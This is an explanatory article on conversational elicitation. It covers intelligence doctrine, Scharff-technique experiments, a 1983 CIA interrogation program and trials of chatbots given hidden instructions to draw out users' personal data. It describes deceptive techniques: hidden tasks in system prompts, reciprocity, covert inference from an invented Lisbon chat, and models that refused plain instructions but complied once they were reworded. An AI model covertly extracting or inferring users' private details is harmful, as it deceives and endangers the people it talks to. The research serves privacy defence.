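# Conversational Elicitation by AI: Drawing Out Personal Information for Social Engineering and Intelligence Gathering

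## What conversational elicitation is

Conversational elicitation means drawing information out of a person through talk without making the purpose of the talk plain. Intelligence officers practise it on people who know something useful, and fraudsters on people who have something worth stealing. Doctors and researchers need most of the same skills, though they normally explain why they are asking. Since 2023 computer scientists have also studied whether chatbots can do it, partly because one operator could run a chatbot in thousands of conversations at once. (AI researchers also use the word "elicitation" in an unrelated sense, for getting a model to show its full abilities in a test.)

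American government bodies define elicitation slightly differently. The US Army's *FM 2-22.3* (2006), a field manual on gathering intelligence from human sources, describes it as gaining information from someone who is "not aware of the specific purpose for the conversation". The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) helps American defence contractors guard against spies. Its leaflet for their staff, *Elicitation* (2021), sets a stricter test, under which the target does not realise that anyone is collecting information from them. The leaflet counts written exchanges as well as spoken ones. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* page describes elicitation as collecting information without raising suspicion that anyone is after specific facts.

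The difference between the two definitions matters for chatbots. If a chatbot keeps asking for a user's age, job and town without explaining why, the user can see that it is trying to collect facts. By the FBI's wording this is failed elicitation, but by the Army's it still qualifies because the purpose stays hidden. Experiments with chatbots include both blunt questioning like this and disguised questioning. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 502 people, in which a participant who met the blunt version wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Only the Army's looser definition covers all of this research.

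All the official definitions of elicitation assume that somebody has a goal. The Army manual describes it as planned and systematic, with a specific objective and normally a specific source. People also tell chatbots a great deal that nobody set out to get. Earlier studies of ChatGPT logs, which Zhan and colleagues review, found users pasting in medical records and payslips. Such disclosure raises its own privacy problems, but it isn't elicitation unless the conversation has an objective.

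### Interrogation, phishing and inference

Interrogation, in the Army's usage, is the questioning of a person in custody. *FM 2-22.3* allows interrogators to use false identities within limits, and recommends asking irrelevant questions to conceal what they are after. A prisoner may well not know which of their answers mattered, but they know they are being interrogated and can decide to keep quiet, while someone who thinks a conversation is small talk has no reason to.

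Phishing usually seeks one action, such as a click or a typed password. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a fraudulent request by email or website from someone posing as a reputable business or person. An elicitor, by contrast, may use their real name and never ask for anything that sounds secret. DCSA warns that even unclassified fragments, gathered over a long period, can give an adversary what it wanted. Both practices fall under social engineering, which NIST's *social engineering* entry describes as tricking someone into revealing information that helps an attack on systems or networks. They can also be used together, since a phishing message is more convincing when its sender already knows where the victim banks.

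Attribute inference means working out facts about a person from text that does not state them. It requires no questions and no contact with the person. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, a leading model of that year, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, lists automated profiling and social engineering as separate misuses of language models. A chatbot can combine them by steering a conversation until the user writes something revealing, whereas someone profiling old forum posts has only what the author happened to write.

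### How a chatbot can do it

A language model estimates which words are likely to follow a given text. Large language models, trained on enormous amounts of writing, do this well enough to hold a conversation. A company or hobbyist can turn one into a chatbot by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with each user's messages and that the user normally never sees. A harmless system prompt might set a tone or restrict the chatbot to cooking questions.

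Staab and colleagues wrote down what happens when the instructions are not innocent. Let $T_p$ be the public task, for instance being a helpful travel assistant, and $T_h$ a hidden task, such as finding out personal facts about the user. The system prompt combines them:

$$S = (T_p, T_h)$$

Each round $i$ of the conversation then has three parts. The user sends a message $m_i$. The model produces a hidden response $r_i^h$, which only the operator can read and which might list what the user has revealed so far. The model then produces a public response $r_i^p$, which is the only part the user sees. The scheme succeeds if the chatbot fulfils $T_h$ and the user never finds out that $T_h$ exists.

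*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model with different letters. Its attacker knows nothing about the victim beforehand, whereas a human social engineer often researches a target first. The attacker also doesn't need access to the AI model's inner workings, only the ability to write its instructions.

In an invented example, a woman asks a travel assistant for ideas for four days in Lisbon in October. The operator has secretly instructed the assistant to learn her home city. The assistant suggests two neighbourhoods to stay in, mentions that the cheapest flights tend to leave early, and asks whether a dawn start would bother her. She replies that early is fine, but she would need a taxi because the Luas doesn't go to the airport. The Luas is Dublin's tram network. The assistant records "home city: probably Dublin" in a hidden response, giving the tram as the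 reason, and publicly recommends a Friday flight and taking only hand luggage.

She never stated where she lives, and the assistant never asked. The entry in the hidden notes is a guess, since she might be a student there for the term or a visitor who knows the trams. A persistent system would look for a natural way to check it in a later round. The question about dawn flights was also a good one for a travel assistant to ask. An honest assistant would probably have been more direct and asked which airport she was flying from. People seem to readily assume that a chatbot has a good reason for its questions. When Zhang and colleagues tried hidden tasks on 84 participants, users often assumed the chatbot needed the answers in order to help them.

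### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A developer can get this behaviour out of a model in several ways, which differ in cost and in where the behaviour ends up.

Prompting steers a model through instructions without changing the model itself. Zhan and colleagues needed only a system prompt to turn ordinary, freely downloadable models into chatbots that sought personal information. The models refused when plainly instructed to do this, but complied when the instructions were reworded. Prompting needs little technical skill, and several platforms let anyone publish a chatbot by writing a prompt. OpenAI's store alone held more than three million custom chatbots when Zhan and colleagues wrote. However, a model may stop following its instructions. Mistral 7B, one of the smaller models in their trial, typically asked for personal details in the first two or three rounds, but went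 back to just answering once a participant asked it a question.

To fine-tune a model, the developer collects examples of the wanted behaviour and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until it tends to produce similar text. This requires data, computing power and access to the weights, and Zhan and colleagues report that makers of malicious chatbots mostly prefer prompting for that reason. Zhang and colleagues also used prompting alone, but thought that fine-tuning could make such a system more flexible and more harmful. It could also make the system harder to detect, because a platform can check a system prompt for suspicious instructions, but a fine-tuned model might not need any.

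Reinforcement learning replaces examples with a score. The system tries something, receives a number for how well it went, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored highly. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, applied this to facts that people know but hold back. Write $I$ for everything relevant that the person knows, $\hat{I}_t$ for what the system has gathered by round $t$, and $d$ for the distance between the two. The reward for a round is the share of the remaining gap that the round closed:

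$$r_t = \frac{d(\hat{I}_{t-1}, I) - d(\hat{I}_t, I)}{d(\hat{I}_{t-1}, I)}$$

If distance is the number of missing facts, a round that cuts it from ten to eight gets a reward of 0.2, while one that cuts it from four to two gets 0.5, although each round reveals two facts. Dividing by the distance at the start of the round keeps the reward from shrinking near the end of a conversation, when few facts are left to find.

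Wang and colleagues use this reward to train a small chooser, which picks an instruction based on the conversation so far. Each instruction in its prepared pool represents a different style of questioning. The language model, which is not retrained with this reward, then writes the question. Other developers could use a similar reward to train the language model itself.

Computing $r_t$ requires knowing $I$, the full list of facts about a person, which nobody has for a real stranger. Training therefore relies on simulated users, which are models playing people whose facts are on file. Wang and colleagues built theirs from real legal case documents. Their framework also assumes that a person will give up damaging information once a question is specific enough and fits the context. A high score in training therefore shows that a model can draw information out of users who behave this way, but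 only suggests that it can do so with real people, who can lie, change the subject or close the window.

### Why the capability is dual-use

None of the skills used in elicitation is sinister in itself. The FBI brochure on elicitation gives the example of a surprise party, whose organiser has to find out a friend's schedule and tastes without revealing why. Good doctors ask follow-up questions, respond with sympathy and remember what someone told them last month, and so do fraudsters who take their time. Zhan and colleagues call social AI a double-edged sword for this reason. Designers had long tried to make chatbots warm and good at building rapport, and a sympathetic manner also made one of Zhan and colleagues' malicious chatbots seem harmless.

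The work of Wang and colleagues falls on this line. They intend their method for clinics and legal advice, where a client who hides an embarrassing fact may get worse help. The method targets facts that people withhold out of privacy or self-protection, and they note that the pool of instructions can include adversarial ones. A defence lawyer needs to know about a client's weak alibi, but the other side would like to know too, and much the same questions would bring it out.

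Concealment is a reasonable first test of whether a particular conversation is harmful, since a doctor asking about symptoms has no need to conceal anything. But it does little to separate harmful capabilities from benign ones. A model that has become good at asking people about their symptoms has learned to ask about things they find hard to discuss, and a new system prompt can redirect that skill to another purpose. Organisations already openly run AI interviewers with the same basic abilities.

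Concealing the purpose of a conversation is sometimes acceptable. Zhan and colleagues told participants only that the study concerned the experience of talking to a chatbot, because people who knew the real purpose would have behaved differently and the results would have meant little. An ethics board approved the plan, the researchers explained everything afterwards, and anyone who objected could withdraw their data. The researchers did practise elicitation on the public, but their purpose, the consent they obtained and the limits on what they did with the answers made it acceptable. A fraudster who runs the same chatbot can be condemned on the same criteria. Little of this is visible in a transcript. DCSA similarly tells contractors' staff that a human elicitor's talk can be hard to distinguish from an innocent, friendly conversation.

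### What people say, whether it is true, and what it gives away

Studies of elicitation measure different things under similar names, and the results are easy to misread unless one keeps them apart.

The simplest measure is how much people say. Zhan and colleagues used software to count the pieces of personal information in each conversation, across 103 categories from names to bank details. This kind of count is good for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't distinguish real names from invented ones, and some participants made details up, including one who gave the name "Knight".

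Whether the disclosed details are true therefore has to be checked separately. The same team asked participants whether they had given false details, then compared a sample of conversations with the recruitment platform's records. Among those who admitted faking and whose details the team could check, 40 of 41 had given something that did not match the records. Among those who said they had been truthful, 17 of 20 matched. These self-reports were mostly accurate, but the records covered only basics such as age, gender and country, so nobody verified what participants said about their health or income.

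A conversation can reveal more than people say outright. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play users who were instructed not to reveal their location, age or sex, while a second copy of GPT-4 chatted with them and tried to infer those facts. The chatbot's best guess was right 59% of the time. That average slightly overstates its skill, because random guessing would get sex right about half the time and the chatbot managed only 68%. Its 60% accuracy on location is more impressive, given how many places there are to choose from. Both sides of the conversation were models, and real people might be more careful or much less careful.

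The measures can give conflicting results for the same chat. If the woman planning her Lisbon trip had given a false name and then mentioned the tram, a count of disclosures would include the name, a check for truth would exclude it, and the operator would still have learned her city from the tram.

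## Elicitation in intelligence work: doctrine and laboratory tests

The US Army manual teaches elicitation to "collectors", the soldiers who gather information from people, while the FBI and DCSA write for people whom a foreign collector might approach. They describe much the same techniques. The FBI brochure lists 21, along with ten ordinary tendencies that elicitors exploit, such as the wish to be polite to strangers. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a note for American researchers, still refers readers to the FBI and DCSA guides.

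### Preparing and steering the conversation

The Army treats elicitation as a method for when conventional questioning would not work. The collector decides what information is needed and picks a person likely to have it. The collector then reads any files on that person and may watch them for a while to learn their habits and tastes. Its manual recommends approaching people in their natural surroundings, where they will be less suspicious. DCSA, which defends against elicitation, tells contractors' staff that elicitors often try to meet them away from work, because people relax there and may be drinking.

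The collector starts with harmless subjects such as sport. This stage might take a few minutes, but with a wary or valuable source the Army allows for weeks or months of meetings that seem accidental. The collector then moves gradually towards the topic of interest, and returns to harmless subjects if the other person reacts badly. To keep the person talking about the topic, the collector can ask what they meant by something or pose a hypothetical case.

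All this takes a lot of a collector's time. It is also hard to record, because taking notes would look odd in a casual chat. The Army notes that memory is often the only option in elicitation, and that relying on it alone is generally the least accurate way to keep a record. A chatbot avoids both problems, because its conversations are already text and a slow approach over several weeks takes very little of its operator's time.

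### Why people answer

According to the FBI, flattery works because people want to feel appreciated and say more about a subject when someone praises them. In the Army's version, the collector acts as a fascinated listener with the same interests and lets the other person feel that they are leading the conversation. With a captured pilot, the collector might first ask what flying is like, then gradually move to what a particular aircraft can do. Flattery can also work on modest people. DCSA points out that some people respond to praise by crediting others, which still keeps them talking about the work.

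Elicitors can make a secret seem not worth keeping by pretending to know it already. The FBI describes elicitors who claim to share knowledge or associates with the target, or who cite real or invented reports so that the target thinks the facts are already public. The Army teaches interrogators a version called "we know all". The collector asks questions he can already answer, and supplies the answer himself whenever the prisoner hesitates. Once the prisoner believes that his answers add nothing, the collector slips in questions he needs answered.

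The manual describes several drawbacks of "we know all". The approach takes long preparation, and the collector has to memorise much of the material because working from notes could show how little information he has. He can't write down a new fact without revealing that it was new. A shrewd prisoner may also reply that a collector who already knows everything doesn't need his answers.

A false statement exploits the urge to correct people. DCSA notes that an elicitor can attribute the error to someone else's research, and that this works especially well on a target who knows the field. In bracketing, a related technique, the elicitor suggests a high and a low figure and waits for the target to narrow the range. In both cases the target probably feels they are setting the record straight, and may not notice they are also revealing information. The Army teaches a more confrontational technique,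 provocation, in which the collector challenges what the source has said so that the source defends it with further detail. It calls this the more dangerous approach because a challenge made before the two have established shared interests can end the relationship.

Trading confidences relies on reciprocity. The elicitor offers something that sounds private or valuable, and DCSA explains that the target then feels obliged to share something in return. The FBI warns that the elicitor may only be pretending to confide. Army collectors sometimes use real information to draw a source out, and are instructed in the manual not to give away more than they gain. A chatbot can make up a confidence whenever one would be useful, and researchers have tried reciprocity in chatbots.

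An elicitor can also bury the important topic in the middle of a conversation. In the FBI's example, the talk moves from the economy to government spending, then to possible defence cuts, and finally to how those cuts would affect the target's own programme. Each step follows from the one before, so no question seems abrupt. A good elicitor then returns to general subjects, which probably helps because people tend to remember the beginning and end of a conversation better than the middle.

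Official advice isn't always consistent. The FBI lists the leading question, a yes-or-no question that contains a presumption, among the techniques that elicitors use. The Army tells its collectors to avoid yes-or-no questions in most cases, because they make lying easy and because a frightened or eager source will give whatever answer seems to be wanted. The two may differ only because they serve different purposes. A counterintelligence brochure should mention anything a stranger might try, including techniques that work badly, so inclusion on the FBI's list is weak evidence that a technique is effective.

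The FBI suggests defences such as changing the subject, pointing the questioner to public sources and giving a bland answer. It also recommends replying "Why do you ask?", which a person with an innocent reason can easily answer.

### Approaches through professional networks

Elicitors no longer need to arrange a meeting that seems accidental. The FBI brochure already described "ruse interviews", in which a caller posing as a headhunter asks about someone's experience and recent projects. Networking sites suit this pretext because their members post their work histories and expect strangers to contact them about work.

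British officials have described the practice in the most detail. In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned members of parliament that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn profiles to contact people "at scale" on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. MI5 said they wanted to collect information and prepare for long-term relationships, partly through recruitment agents and consultants, according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025). NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that the approaches included job interviews and paid commissions to write reports, often through cover companies.

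A person who accepts such a commission knows that somebody wants information, and may charge for it, but doesn't know who the client really is or what the report is for. This fits the Army's definition of elicitation better than DCSA's, since the target knows that someone is collecting information.

Advice to potential targets focuses on the first contact. NPSA's *Think before you link*, a campaign by Britain's protective security authority, sets out four steps: recognise suspect profiles, realise the threat, report it to a security manager and remove the contact. The FBI's *Think before you link* uses the same steps and recommends accepting only people whom users know or whose identity they have checked. Removing a contact promptly is partly meant to protect colleagues. The BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* reports a concern that once one employee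 accepts a fake profile, others become more willing to do so.

Official figures on the scale of the problem are less reliable than they appear. The BBC article gives MI5's figure of at least 10,000 British people approached on LinkedIn over five years. The UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online* gives a figure of over 10,000 "in the last year", on sites including LinkedIn and Facebook. Both could be right, since they cover different sites and perhaps different dates, but the matching numbers suggest that a single estimate has been attached to two different periods.

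### Hanns Scharff's method

Most laboratory research on elicitation concerns the methods of Hanns Scharff (1907–1992), who questioned captured Allied fighter pilots for the German air force in the Second World War and later explained his methods to the Pentagon. He hid from his prisoners which facts he wanted and whether they had just given him one.

The psychologist Simon Oleszkiewicz, in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, sets out how Scharff worked. Scharff noticed that prisoners tried to say little. They also tried to work out what he was after so that they could withhold it, but saw no point in hiding what he already knew. Psychologists have broken his response down into five tactics:

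- He was friendly and avoided coercion.
- He did not press for information, and instead told stories that left openings for the prisoner to fill.
- He created an illusion of knowing it all, often by beginning with a long and accurate account of what he had already learned.
- He made claims for the prisoner to confirm or deny, in place of direct questions.
- When a prisoner told him something new, he treated it as unimportant or as old news.

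This might work better than ordinary questioning because a direct question shows the source what the interviewer wants and that the interviewer doesn't have it. Oleszkiewicz's CREST article reports that sources who faced explicit questions concluded that the interviewer knew very little, so almost anything they said would help. Scharff's opening story, by contrast, made him seem to know a lot. It also included the safe answers, so a prisoner who wanted to appear cooperative had to add something to what Scharff had just told him.

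Suppose a journalist has learned that two companies will merge in May, but not who will run the new firm. If she asks an employee who the chief executive will be, she reveals what she doesn't know. If she instead recounts the whole story of the merger and remarks that the finance director must be delighted, the employee may agree, or may correct her and say that the finance director is leaving. The journalist nods as if she had already heard this and moves on to the new offices.

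The method needs a source who is at least partly willing to talk, since someone who refuses to speak can ignore a story as easily as a question. It also needs real information to start with. A chatbot that has no information about its user at the start, like those that Zhang and colleagues tested, can't open with an impressive account of the user's life, but an operator who had bought a leaked customer database could.

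### The experiments

To test the technique, Pär Anders Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and their colleagues needed people who had secrets and some reason to share them. *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, the first scientific test, gave 93 participants information about a fictional terrorist attack and told them to reveal neither too much nor too little. Oleszkiewicz's thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence*, calls people with these instructions "semi-cooperative". In one of its studies, interviewers questioned 60 such people by phone. Researchers usually compare the technique with the "direct approach", which mixes open-ended and specific questions.

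The researchers judge an interview on three things that can vary independently: how much new information the source gave, whether she could tell what the interviewer was after, and whether she knew how much she had revealed. If a source mentions ten facts and the interviewer already had four of them, six are new. If she thinks only three were new, she has underestimated how much new information she gave. Because the researchers wrote the plot, they know every fact a source could reveal and can check each one.

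According to CREST's article, the Scharff technique consistently produced more new information than direct questions in early tests and hid the interviewer's aims better. Sources interviewed this way also underestimated how much they had revealed, whereas those who answered direct questions tended to overestimate it.

*Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* mostly fits that pattern. Interviewers spoke to 66 students three times each, using the Scharff technique with half and the direct approach with the rest. Over the three interviews combined, the Scharff group revealed significantly more new information. They also underestimated how much they had revealed, but by too little to rule out chance.

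*Eliciting information from small cells of sources* found that the two techniques produced equal amounts of new information. Its 180 participants belonged to groups of three who knew about the same planned attack, and interviewers questioned each member alone. Scharff sources again thought they had revealed less than they had, and they overestimated how much the other members of their group had revealed, so a real conspirator who made both mistakes would have a poor idea of who had leaked the information.

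The result was similar when professionals did the interviewing. Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *The Scharff technique*, trained about half of 37 military officers and compared them with the rest. According to Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine, both groups gathered equal amounts of information about the attack, and their sources were equally willing to talk to them again, but the trained officers were better at hiding what they wanted to know. One plausible reason for the tie is that the untrained officers were free to use whatever experience had taught them, while earlier experiments compared the technique with a fixed list of questions.

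That experience seldom included anything like Scharff's tactics. Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017), in *Eliciting information from human sources*, had already given Scharff training to half of a group of 64 Norwegian police handlers experienced with informants. Blue Line reports that the officer study replicated work with police handlers, in which professionals rarely used the tactics unprompted but could learn to question people less obtrusively. If so, intelligence officers don't normally use the technique, but they or a machine may be able to learn it.

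In *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, Luke (2020) concluded from the combined experiments that the technique elicits more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable and leads people to underestimate what they have revealed, but that many questions remained open. The null results therefore don't overturn the general finding. They suggest that the gain in information depends on the setting and on who is asking, and that an interviewer can hide their interests better without learning any more.

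Two further experiments bear more directly on the official advice. In one, with 119 participants, some interviewers made only correct claims for the source to confirm, and others mixed in incorrect ones. Correct claims alone drew out more new information. This is some evidence against using deliberate false statements, although a guarded source in an interview is not much like an engineer at a conference who can't resist correcting a mistake. In the other experiment, which tested a defence, researchers told half of the 120 sources to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew and to offer only that. Even with this advice, the sources failed to do so because they had misjudged how much the interviewer knew.

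### What role-play leaves out

Real informants have more to lose than the students who take part in experiments. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* describes someone who could help the police stop a drug gang. Telling them about the gang would make the neighbourhood safer but could bring reprisals, so the same information serves one of the informant's goals and damages another. Experimenters imitate this conflict by telling participants to help a little and hold a little back, but a participant who gets the balance wrong risks only a poor performance in the study.

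The instruction also determines in advance whether participants are willing to talk at all, which varies enormously outside the laboratory. The secrets aren't their own, but facts about an invented plot that they learned shortly before the interview. A person chatting about their health or their street has known those facts for years and may not think of them as secrets. The experiments are good evidence that an interviewer's apparent knowledge affects what guarded people say, but weaker evidence about casual disclosure of personal details, which most chatbot research measures.

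### A computer interrogator in 1983

The CIA tried using a program as an interrogator long before language models existed. An article the agency released from its in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the attempt. The program, called Analiza, ran on a microcomputer and played an interrogator working for a foreign power. Its subject was a CIA agent under the pseudonym Joe Hardesty.

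Reason's *Revealed* quotes the article's explanation of how Analiza worked. The program searched Hardesty's answers for key words and phrases and used them to form a reply. It could also change the subject using a stored bank of questions. It recorded which topics it had covered, so it accumulated more information about him over successive sessions. It also recorded which subjects he dwelt on and kept a profile of how hostile, inquisitive, talkative and understandable he was. It could ask questions about these traits.

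The published extracts are more comic than sinister. Analiza warns Hardesty that he may not leave the country for a long time, refuses to explain the threat, asks whether he works for the CIA, and accuses him of lying when he denies it. Often it just answers his questions with questions. The article calls the program primitive and crude. Journalists disagree about its purpose. Szoldra, in *6 Of The Most Fascinating Stories From The CIA's Huge Archive*, says the CIA was using it to help officers withstand interrogation, while Vice's *The CIA Used Artificial Intelligence to Interrogate Its Own Agents* describes training recruits only as a possible application.

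With one subject and no human interrogator for comparison, the trial can't show whether the program was good at getting information. Threats and accusations are also close to the opposite of elicitation, because they tell the subject what the interrogator suspects. Analiza's design is more interesting than its dialogue. It couldn't hold a normal conversation, but it kept a hidden, running profile of the person and used it to choose what to ask, much as the hidden responses do in Staab and colleagues' scheme for a malicious chatbot.

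### How often the techniques succeed

The Army manual gives success rates for direct questioning but not for flattery, provocation or its other approaches, and it warns that none of these is guaranteed to work. It says that direct questions were effective 90 percent of the time in the Second World War, and 95 percent in Vietnam, Grenada, Panama and the 1991 Gulf War. Unofficial studies suggested that they worked far less well in Afghanistan and Iraq. The manual adds that a prisoner who answers may still be lying, and that the people with the most valuable information tend to be the most security-conscious.

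*A Scientific Perspective on the 2006 U.S. Army Field Manual 2-22.3* (2020), an outside review, states that nobody has ever empirically evaluated or validated the manual's interrogation techniques and approaches, and that only some are consistent with current psychological science. *Validity and effectiveness of interrogation techniques* (2024), a meta-analysis in the journal *Military Psychology*, found that psychological research still lagged behind practice. The manuals and leaflets are therefore good evidence of what practitioners do, what they think works and what they fear from adversaries, but not of how likely a given person is to give something away.

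Counterintelligence figures don't fill the gap. MI5's figure of 10,000 is the number of people fake profiles approached, and most of them may have ignored the message or revealed nothing of value. DCSA asks contractors' staff to report any suspicious conversation, but the FBI points out that the target of a skilled elicitor may never realise what happened, so these reports will include many clumsy attempts and miss many of the successful ones.

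## Controlled trials of chatbots that seek personal information

A controlled trial can estimate how often elicitation works, at least for people like its participants, because the researchers know how many people each chatbot spoke to and can compare chatbots given different instructions. Most of the evidence about chatbots comes from two trials, one run by Zhan and colleagues from London with a partner in Spain, and the other by Zhang and colleagues in Beijing.

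### What people tell ordinary chatbots

People tell chatbots a good deal about themselves without being asked, so a malicious chatbot should be judged by how much more it gets. Logs of real conversations give a rough idea of this baseline. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found medical records and payslips in ChatGPT logs from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to publish.

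*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) relied mainly on WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. In a sample of 5,000, a commercial detector found identifying details in over 70% of queries, even though WildChat's curators had already tried to remove them. Most were names of people and organisations, some of which probably belonged to characters in stories. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive matters that such detectors miss, such as drug use or sexual preferences. About half of the translation requests contained identifying details, presumably because people paste in whole letters and emails.

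Other researchers have found lower rates. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal data in 35% of nearly 135,000 conversations held between 2023 and 2025. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from the complete ChatGPT histories of users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only 8% among 100,342 publicly shared conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini.

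These figures differ so much because they measure different things. A detector that flags every name will produce a high figure, while a sample of published conversations may produce a low one, because people probably avoid publishing chats that reveal much about themselves. The two figures near 35% aren't comparable, since one is a share of conversations and the other a share of single messages. Both also depend on a language model's labels, and in *Bowling with ChatGPT* the labels for personal data were right only 79% of the time. The logs support the loose conclusion that people often reveal something personal in an ordinary chat, but that many chats reveal nothing personal.

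Longer conversations seem to reveal more. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that 60% of the disclosures in longer chats came in the last quarter, and suggest that people may gradually stop thinking about privacy. People may also disclose more because their requests become more specific as a chat goes on and need more detail.

In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 American chatbot users, who were generally uncomfortable about sharing personal data. They were most cautious about credit card numbers, social security numbers and phone numbers, and more relaxed about their tastes and relationships. The trials test whether people are as careful as they say when a chatbot asks for personal information.

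### The London trial

Zhan and colleagues made twelve chatbots by combining each of four sets of instructions with each of three freely available models. Two of the models were small (Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) and one was much larger (Llama 3 70B), where "7B" means 7 billion weights.

The benign chatbot had only a default instruction to chat. The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn. The user-benefit chatbot answered the user's question before asking for something personal, on the theory that people will trade privacy for something useful. The reciprocal chatbot also helped before asking, and it imitated human elicitors who trade confidences by sympathising, telling short stories about other people's experiences, avoiding judgement and promising confidentiality.

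The team recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. It excluded those who failed attention checks, barely chatted or gave the same answer to every survey question. That left 502 people, with 40 to 45 for each chatbot. All had used chatbots before, their average age was 37, and most lived in Britain, elsewhere in Europe or the United States. The researchers assigned each person to one chatbot at random, which made it unlikely that one chatbot would get more talkative people than the others. Participants talked about whatever they liked and then answered questions about what they thought of the chatbot.

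Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using the 103 categories. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed closely with the software's, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An older tool scored only 0.32.

Most people gave the benign chatbot little or no personal information that the software counted. All three malicious chatbots collected significantly more. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected similar amounts, and both collected significantly more than the reciprocal one.

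| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Perceived privacy risk | Share of the 40 people confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to none | Low | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | High | 40% |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | High | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | Between benign and the other two | Lowest of the three malicious chatbots | 10% |

The researchers predicted that the user-benefit chatbot would collect the most, but it did not outperform the direct one. This may be because the two behaved similarly. The direct chatbot answered the user's question before asking its own in 54% of its conversations, although nobody had instructed it to.

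Participants most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health problems and income less often. That fits what Americans told Gumusel and colleagues. Participants may have been withholding this information, but the chatbots may also have asked for it less.

### Why the reciprocal chatbot looked best

The reciprocal chatbot collected the fewest details of the malicious chatbots, although Desmarais (2025), in *'Malicious' AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, wrote for Euronews that chatbots using empathy or emotional support "extracted the most information".

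The mistake is understandable given the researchers' own summaries. In the introduction to their paper, Zhan and colleagues describe reciprocity as most effective at collecting personal data, and in their USENIX Security conference slides they call the reciprocal chatbot "the most effective" of the malicious ones. Their reasons for preferring it concerned how people felt about it and whether people told it the truth.

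Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one and found its questions just as relevant and justified. None reported discomfort with it, whereas participants expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. One person asked the user-benefit chatbot for advice on changing jobs and mentioned awkward relations with colleagues. The chatbot asked what had happened with the colleagues, and in the same message asked for the person's name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills and had to repeat the request. The reciprocal chatbot usually tied its questions to what the user had brought up.

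The check against Prolific's records confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the user-benefit one, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one. These counts don't show what share of each chatbot's users lied. A direct chatbot is more likely to ask for the basic details that the records covered, so lies told to the reciprocal chatbot may have been harder to catch. However, in the survey of all participants, people were also significantly more likely to report giving false or incomplete details to the direct and user-benefit chatbots than to the other two.

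The reciprocal chatbot got fewer details, but a larger share of them were probably true. The paper doesn't report how many were true, so it is unclear which chatbot got more true details. For example, if a direct chatbot collected ten details from someone and four were false, it would still have one more true detail than a reciprocal chatbot that collected five, all true. But its operator wouldn't know which six to believe. An operator who wants material for a single fraud might accept that. One who wants the person to return would probably prefer the reciprocal chatbot, but the trial had only one session per person and could not test this.

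It is also unclear why the reciprocal chatbot collected less, since the three malicious chatbots asked for personal information about equally often. One plausible reason is the way the information was counted. A blunt request for a name and an age can produce two items, while a long account of a family quarrel might count as only one or two but tell the operator much more.

The trial also cannot show which part of the reciprocal approach worked, because the chatbot used all the parts together. In their comments, a few participants called the stories about other people "inauthentic" or unnecessary coming from a machine, and one objected that an AI had no need for the information. Nobody complained about the supportive tone. A chatbot that dropped the stories and kept the sympathy might therefore do better, as Zhan and colleagues suggest.

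### The web form and the "12.5 times" figure

A malicious operator could also collect personal details with an ordinary web form. To see what conversation adds, Zhan and colleagues later recruited 50 more people and showed them an optional form before a promised chat. The form offered a more personalised experience in return for details such as age, income and religion, and had an open text box for anything else.

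Only 12 of the 50 people (24%) filled in any fields. Three completed every field, and all three gave false information. The researchers compared these results with those of two of the twelve chatbots, the user-benefit and reciprocal versions of the large Llama model, chosen as the most successful. Those chatbots got personal information from 39 of 40 people and 40 of 43. The figure of "over 90%" for malicious chatbots therefore describes only these two, not all nine malicious chatbots.

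People also gave the form and the chatbot different kinds of information. In the form's open box, they wrote that they liked country music or travel. Someone who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up sharing details no form would have had a field for, including that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother still opposed the marriage.

Part of the gap comes from the form's design. Its button for continuing without giving any data made refusing easy, whereas a person in a chat has to ignore a question or say no. The researchers also ran the form separately, rather than randomly assigning people to it or the chatbots. And they compared the share of individual questions that people answered in the two chats (84% and 88%) with the share of people who completed every field of the form (6%), which is a much harder test. The difference between 24% and over 90% is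 too large for these problems to explain entirely, but it is a rough estimate of what conversation adds.

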